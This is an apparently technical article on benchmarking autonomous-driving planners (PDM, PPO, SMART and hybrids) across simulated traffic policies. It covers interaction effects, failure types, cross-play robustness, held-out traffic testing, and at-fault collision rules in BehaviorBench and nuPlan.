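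All of these measurements come from the recorded human drive, so no planner's weaknesses shaped the selection, whereas PDM-Closed's shaped Test14-hard. However, the multiplier prevents a scene in which the ego drives straight ahead from scoring above 0.5, so the set favours turns and lane changes. PDM can't change lanes, so the multiplier is partly responsible for its low scores on Interactive1k.

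### One failure sets the score to zero

Each episode receives a score between 0 and 1, which the published tables multiply by 100:

$$\text{score} = (1-C)(1-R)\,G \times (0.2\,\text{comfort} + 0.5\,\text{alignment} + 0.3\,\text{centring})$$

$C$ is 1 if the ego has an at-fault collision, $R$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches the goal. Comfort falls with every time step of hard acceleration or jerk. Alignment is the share of steps on which the car points within 15° of its lane's direction. Centring drops from 1 to 0 as the car's average distance from the centre line grows to 2 m. The formula multiplies the outcomes, so a planner can't make up for a crash by driving smoothly.

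In practice the score depends almost entirely on whether the car reaches its goal. An episode ends at the first collision or exit from the road, so a car that crashes never reaches its goal and scores zero, even if the rules blame the other driver. A car that runs out of time also scores zero. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the benchmark, gives the time limit as 91 steps, or 9.1 seconds.

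A planner's score is therefore its goal rate multiplied by the average quality of its successful drives. With IDM traffic on Random1k, PDM reached the goal in 67.7% of scenarios with an average quality of 0.94, for a score of 63.9. One PPO network reached the goal in 92.2% of scenarios but scored only 59.9, because the average quality of its successful drives was 0.65.

### The grid and its interaction effects

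These are the scores of four of the planners. The fifth, IDM, scored lower than PDM in every cell. The figures for PPO and the hybrid are averages over three training runs.

| Traffic | Interactive1k: PDM | PPO | SMART | PDM+PPO | Random1k: PDM | PPO | SMART | PDM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.11 | 45.08 | 28.13 | 57.10 | 63.91 | 58.11 | 48.13 | 69.08 |
| PPO | 29.23 | 59.45 | 33.84 | 73.98 | 67.10 | 64.64 | 48.46 | 75.44 |
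| SMART | 30.44 | 47.23 | 36.76 | 62.90 | 61.08 | 56.84 | 46.55 | 68.17 |
| Log replay | 20.68 | 37.07 | 38.29 | 52.37 | 56.87 | 53.43 | 50.07 | 65.10 |
| Aggressive | 20.76 | 46.47 | 23.68 | 53.21 | 55.40 | 58.00 | 41.65 | 63.33 |
| Normal | 14.02 | 42.57 | 18.77 | 46.98 | 53.58 | 55.30 | 38.93 | 61.66 |
| Cautious | 8.42 | 40.14 | 9.96 | 39.10 | 47.66 | 52.31 | 32.88 | 55.46 |
| Mixture | 12.69 | 42.57 | 14.92 | 44.88 | 51.60 | 55.44 | 36.60 | 60.34 |

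On Random1k, PDM beats PPO by 5.80 points with IDM traffic and loses to it by 2.60 with aggressive traffic. The difference between those two leads is the interaction effect:

$$(63.91-58.11)-(55.40-58.00) = 5.80+2.60 = 8.40$$

If the planner and the traffic contributed separately to the score, PDM's lead would be the same in both kinds of traffic and this contrast would be zero. To see the separate contributions, write each score as a sum:

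$$S_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the cells, $\alpha_i$ is how far planner $i$'s row average lies above or below it, and $\beta_j$ is the same for traffic $j$'s average. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is the remainder. For these four cells the average is 58.86. The ego effect is +0.80 for PDM and −0.80 for PPO, and the traffic effect is about +2.16 for IDM and −2.16 for aggressive traffic. Adding the PDM and IDM effects to the average gives 61.81. PDM scored 63.91 with IDM traffic, so the interaction there is +2.10. The other three cells differ from their corresponding sums by the same amount, up or down, and 4 × 2.10 = 8.40.

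Subtracting one planner's score from another's in the same traffic removes $\mu$ and $\beta_j$:

$$S_{ij}-S_{kj} = (\alpha_i-\alpha_k) + (\gamma_{ij}-\gamma_{kj})$$

Harder traffic by itself lowers both planners' scores equally. The first bracket is the same for every traffic policy, so only the second can change which planner is ahead. Without the second bracket, PDM would lead by 1.60 points in both kinds of traffic.

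Splitting all 40 Random1k cells in the same way attributes roughly 65% of the variation (measured as a sum of squares) to the ego, 30% to the traffic and only 4% to the interaction, and some of that 4% is noise. The interaction was still large enough to reverse the order of PDM and PPO, because their averages over the eight traffic policies are only 0.4 points apart. It was too small to put SMART ahead of the hybrid, which leads it by 22 points on average. Testers therefore have the most reason to run the whole grid when choosing between two closely matched planners.

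PPO's 2.60-point lead with aggressive traffic is the least certain part of the example, because another random sample of 1,000 scenes could easily move it by a point or two. The contrast of 8.40 would still be large after a shift of that size.

The reversal also depends on how much weight the score gives to tidy driving. PPO reached more goals than PDM with every traffic policy, so the ranking would not reverse if the score counted only goals. The interaction would remain, however. On Random1k, PPO's advantage in goals reached was 24.5 percentage points with IDM traffic and 32.2 with aggressive traffic. The gap grew by 7.7 points because PDM reached far fewer goals in aggressive traffic, while PPO reached almost as many as before.

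### An exception in the replay results

In Distelzweig and colleagues' table of Interactive1k scores, leaving out the hybrid, PPO scores highest with every traffic policy except log replay, where it ties with SMART. With replay, SMART scores 38.29 and PPO 37.07, with a standard deviation of 3.13 across PPO's three training runs. The paper's text puts PPO first with replay too. This may be because a second table, which breaks the scores into failure types, lists PPO at 39.73 with replay, apparently from just one of the three runs.

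The tie under replay is surprising because PPO averages 19.5 points more than SMART over all eight traffic policies. With replayed traffic, SMART scores 11.9 points more than expected from its row and column averages, the largest interaction in the Interactive1k grid, while PPO scores 8.8 points less than expected. SMART imitates recorded drivers, so when it succeeds it tends to stay near the recorded path, where the replayed cars leave room for it. PPO takes its own routes, and the replayed cars don't make way for it.

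The hybrid has the best score in 15 of the 16 columns across the two sets. The exception is cautious traffic on Interactive1k, where PPO alone is about a point ahead, well within the variation between training runs. The hybrid has an advantage over the other planners because, when it falls back on PPO, it chooses among the actions using the benchmark's scoring formula. It therefore optimizes directly for comfort, alignment and centring as the test measures them.

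### Reversals and the choice of scale

A second comparison of planners across traffic policies shows a larger reversal in ranking, but it is harder to interpret. In *WorldOcc*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested planners that receive the scene as a three-dimensional grid of small labelled cubes. The traffic either replayed recordings, imitated recorded drivers or tried to hit the ego. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner Ego-MLP beat the planner Go-Straight by 0.244 to 0.227 with replayed traffic, but lost by 0.065 to 0.221 with traffic that tried to hit the ego.

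Yet Ego-MLP plans without perceiving its surroundings, and Go-Straight holds a constant speed, so neither can respond to an attacker. Ego-MLP lost 0.179 when the traffic turned adversarial, while no other learned planner lost more than 0.03. Its path may be easy to intercept, or that one result may be an error. Collision counts for both planners in each kind of traffic would help to show which. Without them, the result is poor evidence that Go-Straight copes better with adversarial traffic.

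The apparent interaction between planner and traffic policy also depends on whether one measures losses in points or as percentages. In Feng and colleagues' grid, a reference car that follows the recorded human drive fell from 0.864 with recorded traffic to 0.753 with adversarial traffic, while the best learned planner fell from 0.293 to 0.263. The reference car lost nearly four times as many points, but the losses were 13% and 10% of their original scores. Most of the apparent interaction therefore comes from the learned planner's low starting score. A reversal in the planners' ranking doesn't depend on the scale, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which planner is ahead.

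### Failure profiles

Two pairings with similar scores can fail in different ways. The next table gives the percentage of Interactive1k scenarios that ended in each outcome, for three planners and selected traffic policies. The last column, calculated by subtracting the others from 100, covers episodes in which the ego ran out of time or another car hit it and the ego was not at fault.

| Planner | Traffic | Reached goal | At-fault collision | Left the road | Timeout or no-fault collision |
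|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | SMART | 31.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 67.1 |
| PDM | IDM | 24.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 72.8 |
| PDM | Log replay | 21.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| PDM | Cautious | 8.7 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 81.1 |
| PPO | PPO | 96.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| PPO | IDM | 80.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 15.4 |
| PPO | Log replay | 63.7 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| PPO | Cautious | 69.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 23.0 |
| SMART | SMART | 44.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 44.2 |
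| SMART | IDM | 34.0 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 46.7 |
| SMART | Log replay | 46.4 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 39.6 |
| SMART | Cautious | 12.0 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 49.2 |

**PDM gets stuck.** It misses most goals whatever the traffic, as one would expect of a planner that can't change lanes in scenes that often call for it. Cautious traffic makes this much worse. Suppose a cautious car stops at the entrance to an intersection, 10 m ahead. PDM predicts that the car will still be there in four seconds. All 15 of its candidate trajectories lie in the same lane, so any that makes real progress would hit the car, and PDM waits. Even if the cautious car keeps moving, PDM may not reach its goal by following it. The car loses reward above 10 m/s, so it will usually cover no more than about 90 m in 9.1 seconds, and some goals are further away.

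Most of these scenes were passable, since PPO reached the goal in 69.6% of scenarios with the same cautious traffic and the hybrid did so in 60.1%. PDM fails there because the traffic blocks the lane and PDM cannot get around it.

Cautious traffic also caused more at-fault collisions than IDM traffic. PDM's rate was about four times as high, and the IDM planner's rose from 1.7% to 11.1%. This is probably because cautious cars stop or slow down unexpectedly, and the benchmark always counts the ego as at fault when it hits a stationary car.

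**PPO causes collisions mainly with replayed traffic.** Its at-fault rate is 0.5% among PPO cars, 3.6% to 5.1% with the other reactive traffic and 21.2% with log replay. PPO trained among copies of itself that were good at getting out of the way, and it pushes into gaps that stay open only if the other driver cooperates. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists the same overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons its own self-play policies fell short.

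Replay also raises PDM's at-fault rate, but only from 1.7% with IDM traffic to 3.1%. The interaction is (21.2 − 4.0) − (3.1 − 1.7) = 15.8 percentage points, so most of PPO's increase comes from how PPO in particular drives among cars that can't react. Replayed cars hitting the ego from behind account for little of PPO's 21.2%, because the benchmark counts such a collision as the ego's fault only if the ego was changing lanes.

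With replayed traffic, PPO still reached more goals than SMART, 63.7% against 46.4%. Their scores were tied because SMART drove more neatly in its successful episodes. PPO also had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as SMART, which a developer could not tell from the scores alone.

**SMART leaves the road at similar rates in all traffic, but collides more often when other drivers hesitate.** Its off-road rate stays between 3% and 7% with every traffic policy, so that failure comes mostly from the ego policy. Its collision rate rises from 4.3% among SMART cars to 35.7% among cautious ones. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART's learned model of interaction handles yielding badly. Human drivers rarely stop for no visible reason, so SMART has had few examples from which to learn that it should stop too.

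SMART has its lowest off-road rate, 3.1%, in the traffic where it crashes most. It may not be steering better there. When the first failure ends an episode, a car that collides after four seconds cannot leave the road after six, so an increase in one type of failure tends to reduce the others. A tester should compare all the failure rates before concluding that a planner has improved in one respect.

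The last column of the table is the least satisfactory because it combines timeouts with no-fault collisions, which need different fixes. Wei and colleagues report the two separately for their starting policy, the reward-conditioned network set to drive normally. Over all eight traffic policies on Interactive1k, it timed out in 23.1% of episodes and had a no-fault collision in 4.5%. If other planners are similar, timeouts make up most of the last column.

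Wei and colleagues also tested how many of these failures a better ego could avoid. Their method returns to a moment before a failure in training, lets the ego try again in a different driving style, and trains the network on the attempts that work. In the same test scenarios with the same traffic, the retrained ego reached the goal without a collision in 45.9% of the episodes that had timed out and 38.0% of those that had ended in a no-fault collision. Ordinary further training with the same budget achieved this in only 4.9% and 9.3% of them, respectively. So the traffic wasn't solely responsible for either kind of failure, even for the collisions classed as no-fault.

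### Limits of the grid

BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs. This matters most in the replay column, because the recorded drivers obeyed signals that the planners can't detect. A planner may enter a junction when the light was red in the recording and meet replayed cars that had right of way. This could explain some of PPO's collisions with replayed traffic. PDM drives more cautiously, so it would have fewer collisions of this kind.

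The planners receive the exact positions of up to 31 nearby road users, including any that a real car couldn't see behind a parked truck. The grid therefore doesn't test how a planner deals with a car that suddenly comes into view. All eight columns also contain a little log replay, because pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings even when the cars are reactive, as in nuPlan. BehaviorBench counts every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the ego's fault.

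Four of the columns come from a single network with different settings, and on Random1k they are the only four in which PPO beats PDM. PDM leads with IDM, PPO, SMART and replayed traffic. The network's aggressive and cautious cars drive very differently, but they may share habits from their training. When Wei and colleagues used the same network as the ego on Random1k, it scored 71.79 with aggressive traffic and 62.64 with IDM traffic. PDM scored 8.51 points higher with IDM traffic than with aggressive traffic, so which of the two is harder depends on the planner.

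PDM's off-road rate is another reason for care with these four columns. On Interactive1k, it left the road in about 1% of scenarios with each of the other traffic policies, but in 3.3% to 5.1% with the four from the conditioned network. It is hard to see why aggressive, normal and cautious drivers would all cause a lane-following car to leave the road. The conditioned network controls jerk, whereas PPO controls acceleration and steering, so a tester should first check whether switching the traffic also changed how the simulator moves the ego. If the rise is real, replays should show what the other cars did to cause it. Either way, because four of the eight columns come from one network, they represent only about five independent kinds of traffic, and a plain average gives that network half the weight.

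## Testing a policy with traffic it did not train with

In BehaviorBench, the PPO policy caused far fewer collisions when it drove among copies of itself, as it had in training, than in any other kind of traffic. A policy that learns by trial and error learns what works with the drivers it meets in training, and some of those habits may fail with other drivers. One way to test for this is cross-play, in which the policy drives among policies that were trained separately from it.

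### How two cars learn who goes first

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* explains that driving differs from a game like chess because drivers have separate goals but still have to coordinate. In chess, self-play with a simple reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Drivers may have several conventions that work equally well, and a reward for arriving safely does not favor the one that people use.

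Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and the ego's reward depends on both choices:

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ego goes | −1 (crash) | 1 |
| Ego waits | 0.9 (arrives a little later) | 0 (runs out of time) |

If the other car waits with probability $p$, going earns the ego $2p-1$ on average and waiting earns $0.9(1-p)$, so going is better only when $p$ is above about 0.66. Early in training, the car on the right may happen to wait slightly less often than this. The car on the left then does better by waiting, which makes going even better for the car on the right. Training reinforces this pattern until the car on the right always goes first. Another training run with a different random start can just as easily end with the car on the left always going first.

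Among its own copies, each network succeeds every time and earns an average of 0.95 per car. When a car from the right-first run meets one from the left-first run at the crossroads, both go and crash if the right-first car arrives from the right, and both wait until time runs out if it arrives from the left. Although neither network has changed, the average reward drops to −0.5.

A policy can also learn bad habits from training with traffic that never learns. An ego that trains among IDM cars can rely too much on the car behind braking instantly, which may be why CaRL's score fell so far in dense SMART traffic. Training with replayed traffic can cause a similar problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, policies that trained only against replayed cars had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% when tested with replayed traffic and 0.8–1.2% when tested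 with copies of themselves. They had learned to work around cars that did not react to them, so they had no practice at settling who goes first with a car that does.

### More training with the same partners

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether longer training removes the problem. They trained PPO planners by self-play for 100 billion agent steps, each a tenth of a second of driving by one car, or about 317 years of driving in total. At intervals they saved a copy of the network and ran it on Interactive1k, once with PPO traffic and once with IDM traffic. The at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero throughout training with PPO traffic, but it was about ten times as high with IDM traffic and did not fall steadily as training went on.

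The experiment used two rewards. The simple one gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for a collision or leaving the road. The complex one subtracts 3 points for either failure and adds terms for comfort, lane alignment and other aspects of good driving. The gap between PPO and IDM traffic was even wider with the complex reward.

This is surprising, because the simple reward encourages recklessness. If a car will run out of time unless it pushes through a gap, going is worthwhile whenever $1-q > 0.5q$, where $q$ is the probability of a crash. That allows a crash risk of up to about 67%, ignoring any extra penalty for a fast crash and counting later rewards in full. The complex reward lowers the limit to 25%, counting only its goal and collision terms. But a car can only learn from penalties for collisions it has in training, and by the later stages its copies avoid one another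 so well that few collisions remain.

PPO traffic is easier for other planners too, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole gap. SMART, which never trained with PPO cars, caused a collision in 3.5% of scenarios with PPO traffic and 14.3% with IDM traffic. PDM's rates were 0.9% and 1.7%. PPO's own rate rose eightfold, from 0.5% to 4.0%, the largest proportional increase of the three, but SMART's rose by more percentage points.

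PPO's lack of progress in IDM traffic during training is better evidence. If IDM traffic were merely harder, PPO should still have improved over tens of billions of steps. It had room to improve, since the PDM+PPO hybrid caused a collision in only 0.8% of the same scenarios and reached its goal almost as often as PPO.

The result applies to more steps with the same partners. Adding more starting scenes can help a great deal. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports at-fault collision rates for policies that trained on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes. The test used 200 scenes in which other drivers' paths often crossed the ego's:

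| Training scenes | Self-play, IDM traffic | Self-play, replay | With 30 minutes of human data, IDM traffic | With 30 minutes of human data, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.2% | 33.1% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 29.9% | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

In plain self-play, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut collisions with both kinds of unfamiliar traffic by more than 90%, without adding new partners. A policy that has seen only ten road layouts probably drives badly in any traffic. Collision rates stopped falling beyond 10,000 scenes, and the remaining collisions may have more to do with the partners.

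### Giving the copies different driving styles

GigaFlow kept self-play but gave each car its own reward weights, so the policy trained alongside cautious and assertive versions of itself. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It also needed nine individually tuned reward terms and other random variations, such as "blind" cars that cannot detect some of the vehicles around them.

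Distelzweig and colleagues credit this approach with producing robust, general policies, though they did not test GigaFlow itself. GigaFlow's best-known result comes from driving in traffic made up of its own copies, so it does not show how the policy would perform among cars controlled by SMART or IDM.

Results from BehaviorBench's reward-conditioned network partly answer this question, since it applies GigaFlow's idea on a smaller scale. If its vehicles averaged 9 m/s, its 100 billion steps would cover about 90 million kilometres, roughly an eighteenth of GigaFlow's distance. When set to drive normally with IDM traffic on Interactive1k, it had an at-fault collision rate of 3.7%, only slightly better than PPO's 4.0%.

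The policy did better with other unfamiliar traffic. Wei and colleagues report that it scored 55.7 with replayed traffic, compared with an average of 37.1 for PPO, and 59.0 with SMART traffic, compared with 47.2. Some of that lead comes from tidier driving, which its reward encourages and the benchmark counts in its score. Across all eight traffic policies, it caused a collision in 3.8% of episodes, compared with 6.1% for a PPO network, but it reached its goal less often (68% against 77%). Varied partners may have made the policy more adaptable, but it also drives more carefully.

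### Half an hour of human driving

A little human data can settle which convention a policy learns. In *spiced self-play*, the method from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a small network first learns to imitate the recording car in 200 nine-second Waymo clips, 30 minutes in all. A second network then learns by self-play from scratch, with an extra penalty for straying from the imitator:

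$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual training loss, $o$ is what the car observes, $\tau$ is the imitator, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The penalty is large when the policy gives a low probability to something the imitator would probably do. At the unmarked crossroads, the policy earns the same reward whether the car on the right or the car on the left goes first. If the people in the recordings let the car on the right go first, only that convention avoids the penalty, and a slight push towards it early in training is enough to make the policy learn it.

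On 10,000 random scenes with replayed traffic, 30 minutes of data lowered the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. Using 30 hours of data did not lower it further (0.8%). On the 200 harder scenes, with 50,000 training scenes, the same 30 minutes lowered the rate from 4.9% to 2.6%.

With IDM traffic the gain was smaller and less regular. The rate in the harder scenes was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes, 3.6% with three hours and 2.2% with 30 hours. IDM is a more independent test of these policies than replay, because the imitator learned from Waymo recordings and the replayed traffic comes from other recordings in the same collection.

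Wei and colleagues adapted the method by training the reward-conditioned network for another billion steps with the human penalty added. With replayed traffic, the network's scores barely changed on either set of scenarios. With IDM traffic, its score rose from 62.6 to 69.3 on Random1k but fell from 49.0 to 44.9 on Interactive1k. This isn't a replication, because a penalty added so late may work less well than one present from the start. Still, the results suggest that human data won't reliably prepare a policy for every kind of traffic.

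### Cross-play between training runs

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* provides the most direct evidence against brittle conventions. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates drivers in one city and adapts it to another by self-play on the new city's map. A penalty like the one in spiced self-play keeps the adapted policy close to the original. When NOMAD adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore, the share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to over 90%.

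All of those cars were copies of one policy, so the paper adds two tests with other partners. In the first, the ego drives among replayed vehicles. It reaches its goal far more often than the unadapted policy does, but less often than in self-play, which the paper attributes to the replayed vehicles not sharing its conventions. The second test tries all 25 pairings of policies from five training runs with different random seeds. At the checkpoint with the highest success rate, 94.3% of cars reached their goals in both self-play and cross-play. Over 48 checkpoints in three city transfers, the two rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

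The paper concludes that the gains do not depend on particular partners, which is probably right, but mainly because the gains had so little to do with other drivers. In the Boston-to-Singapore test, the share of cars that left the road and missed their goals fell from 36.0% before adaptation to 0.9% afterwards. Failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Staying on the road does not require other drivers to cooperate, so that improvement should survive a change of traffic.

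A clash of conventions would also be hard to detect with the cross-play test. A car succeeds if it reaches its goal, and collisions do not end the episode, so two cars that both go at the crossroads can pass through each other and still succeed. The success rate would fall only when both cars wait. The median test scene contains three vehicles, and often only some of them are moving. If one scene in a hundred had a conflict over who goes first, and both cars waited in half of those conflicts, the success rate would fall by about half a percentage point, which is no more than the largest difference in the results.

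All five runs also started from the same imitator and stayed close to it, which is a likely reason for their agreement, according to the paper. The test therefore supports using a shared human anchor, but it doesn't show that self-play without one would avoid the problem.

Separate training runs may learn the same behavior even without an anchor. Distelzweig and colleagues trained PPO three times, and the three policies' scores with PPO traffic on Interactive1k had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. If the same network drove the traffic in all three tests, at least two of the policies faced traffic from a different run and scored about as well as the third. In that case, cross-play between seeds would have missed a weakness that IDM traffic exposed.

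### When the test traffic is the training traffic

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, shows how a benchmark can hide the effect of the traffic a policy trains with. Its driving policy learns by trial and error in scenes from nuPlan. By default, IDM drives most background vehicles, a few may brake in front of the ego, and pedestrians follow their recorded movements. In a second configuration, the policy also controls some background vehicles, while IDM or replay moves the rest. Xiaomi's team chose this self-play version for real-world driving because it exposes the policy to more natural interactions.

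They report only a small benefit from self-play on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark, whose reactive mode uses IDM cars and so doesn't reward better interaction. The default policy already averages 93.0 out of 100 across three sets of scenarios with replay and IDM traffic, which leaves little room to improve. nuPlan's reactive test also uses the same kind of traffic as most of the training.

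The explanation is plausible, but the benefit would also be small if self-play had taught the policy very little. Running both versions with SMART traffic in nuPlan would help distinguish these possibilities. If the self-play version did clearly better there, the IDM test had masked an advantage. A tie would not support the preference for self-play.

### CounterPlay's gains with all eight traffic policies

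CounterPlay, Wei and colleagues' method of retrying failed drives, raised scores with every traffic policy in BehaviorBench. It trains the reward-conditioned network for another one billion steps, 1% of the original training. The network's estimates of future reward determine how far back each retry starts, and the car tries five driving styles. A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident as a result. The best retry must also succeed again with fresh random choices before the network learns to imitate it.

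These are the scores on Interactive1k, with the ego set to drive normally. "More self-play" is the same starting network after one billion steps of ordinary training:

| Traffic | Starting network | More self-play | CounterPlay | Gain over more self-play | Gain over starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 49.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| PPO | 66.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| SMART | 59.0 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
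| Log replay | 55.7 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Aggressive | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Normal | 60.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Cautious | 49.4 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Mixture | 59.3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The last four rows are not a held-out test, because the starting network also drives their traffic. The ego trained among copies of that network with reward weights from the whole range. It also practised the exact styles that the benchmark uses for its traffic, since the five retry styles are the benchmark's aggressive, normal and cautious profiles plus two midpoints between them. The overlap is less direct than training on the test traffic itself, because only the retrying car switches to those profiles while the other cars keep their own weights. But a good result with cautious traffic still doesn't show that the policy would cope with a cautious driver from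 another source.

CounterPlay did not train with IDM, SMART or log replay, so these remain independent tests. The PPO traffic is a less independent test because it comes from a similar self-play recipe, although it is a separate network. The gains with the three independent kinds of traffic are large, so CounterPlay improved how the policy drives with traffic it did not train with.

Wei and colleagues also argue that larger gains outside the conditioned family show greater robustness to unfamiliar drivers, but whether the gains are larger there depends on the baseline. The average gain over more self-play is 8.9 points outside the family and 6.9 within it, while the gain over the starting network is 8.0 outside and 8.2 within. The baselines give different results because ordinary self-play lost about two points with SMART and replayed traffic while gaining a little with its own family. That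 looks like overfitting, although the same extra training raised the scores with SMART and replay on Random1k.

Much of CounterPlay's gain may also come from bolder driving. Most of the starting network's failures are timeouts, and switching it from the normal to the aggressive setting raised its average score from 58.5 to 69.9, above CounterPlay's 66.6 in the normal setting. But the switch also raised the starting network's at-fault collision rate from 3.8% to 4.4%, while CounterPlay's rate was 2.6%. So CounterPlay made the policy more willing to go without making it crash more. These collision rates are averages over all eight traffic policies and can hide a higher rate with one of them.

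### Setting up a held-out test

A tester should first list everything that drove alongside the policy in training or that the policy learned to copy. The list should include replayed pedestrians, earlier checkpoints, any human recordings and the settings of every driving style. For some of the policies discussed here it would begin like this:

| Policy | Partners and driving data in training | Traffic left for an independent test |
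|---|---|---|
| PPO in BehaviorBench | Copies of itself | IDM, SMART, replayed vehicles |
| CounterPlay | Copies of itself in many styles | IDM, SMART, replayed vehicles |
| Spiced self-play | Copies of itself, Waymo recordings | IDM |
| DriveZero's default policy | IDM, braking cars, replayed road users | SMART, self-play policies |

SMART is missing from the third row because BehaviorBench's version learned from Waymo recordings too.

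Testers should set aside whole families of traffic policies for testing. If one network supplies cautious, normal and aggressive presets, holding back only the cautious one leaves the test traffic too similar to the training traffic. Holding back a version of IDM with a longer following distance has the same problem, because it still ignores cars in the next lane. A useful test set might contain one rule-based model, one imitation model and one self-play policy from a different training recipe, provided that the ego trained with none of them.

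A policy may fail more often with the reserved traffic because that traffic is unfamiliar, or only because it is harder. To separate these causes, the developer can train a second version of the policy with the reserved traffic included. In BehaviorBench, the developer can do this by setting the share of training traffic that is IDM or replayed cars. If the original version has at-fault collisions in 4% of scenarios with IDM and the second has them in 1%, unfamiliarity accounts for about three percentage points of the original's rate. The second version is useful only for this comparison, because IDM is no longer a held-out test for it.

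The tester should repeat the training with several random seeds. Five seeds give five self-play pairings and 20 cross-play pairings, and the tester should report the average of each group and the worst pairing. The tests must use scenes in which the cars' paths cross, and the tester must count both collisions and deadlocks as failures. Otherwise, the results may not show conflicts over who goes first. The 25 results are not independent, since each network appears in nine of them.

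Finally, at least one reserved family should stay unused until the developer has chosen the final checkpoint. A developer who picks the checkpoint that does best with SMART has used SMART for selection, even if the policy never trained with it. NOMAD's developers had the same problem with scenes because they selected checkpoints by their test results. They reran those checkpoints on 800 new scenes and found similar success rates.

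## Deciding whether the planner caused the collision

A large test produces more collisions than anyone can watch, so benchmarks use a fixed rule to decide which ones were the ego's fault. The rule depends mostly on the two road users' positions and speeds at the moment of contact, and little on what happened before. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) explains that nuPlan penalises only at-fault collisions because most of its road users don't react to the ego. BehaviorBench uses an adapted version of nuPlan's rule.

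### The fault rules step by step

Distelzweig and colleagues give exact thresholds for BehaviorBench. Put in order, their rule works like this, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. If the ego touched a pedestrian or cyclist, it is at fault.
2. If the ego was stationary (slower than 0.1 m/s), it is not at fault.
3. If the other vehicle was stationary, the ego is at fault.
4. If the other vehicle was ahead, within a 60° cone, and the gap was closing at more than 0.5 m/s, the ego is at fault.
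5. In any other collision, from the side or from behind, the ego is at fault only if it was changing lanes. That means it overlapped at least two lanes and was drifting sideways by more than 0.3 m relative to its heading.

The two conditions in step 5 prevent the rule from blaming an ego that merely overlaps a line on a narrow or curved road. The written description is slightly more lenient than its summary table, because it seems to clear the ego of blame whenever a car hits it from behind, even during a lane change.

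nuPlan has no special step for pedestrians and cyclists. Otherwise it begins the same way: a stationary ego is never at fault, and an ego that hits a stationary vehicle always is. A moving ego is at fault if its front hits something, and not if another vehicle hits its rear. For contact at the side, Dauner and colleagues list two situations in which the ego is at fault, when it occupies several lanes and when it is in an intersection. *V-Max* (2025), which reimplements nuPlan's criteria in another simulator, lists only the first.

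### Three collisions

In the first example, the ego drives straight through an intersection in its own lane, and a car from the left hits its rear door. According to Dauner and colleagues' summary, nuPlan counts the collision as the ego's fault because the ego was in an intersection. BehaviorBench doesn't, because the ego was not changing lanes. Neither rule considers right of way, so the ego would be at fault under nuPlan even if the other driver ran a red light, and not at fault under BehaviorBench even if the ego ran one.

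In the second case, the ego moves into the next lane and scrapes a car beside it. The ego is at fault under both rules. In BehaviorBench, the verdict can also depend on timing. Suppose the ego cuts in at 4 m/s ahead of a car that is travelling at 10 m/s and does not brake. With a 6 m gap, the car hits the ego after one second, probably while the ego still straddles the line, so the ego is at fault. With a 15 m gap, the car hits it after 2.5 seconds. By then the ego may have settled into the lane, in which case it is not at fault.

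In the third case, the ego provokes the crash by braking at 8 m/s² for no reason. It is travelling at 15 m/s on an open road, with a car 10 m behind at the same speed. The following driver takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard. The cars collide 1.75 seconds after the ego starts braking, when the ego has slowed to 1 m/s and the follower is still doing 9 m/s. The follower was too close, but there would have been no crash if the ego had kept going. Under both rules, the crash does not count against the planner, because the contact came from behind and the ego stayed in its lane. nuPlan would penalise the harsh braking only as discomfort.

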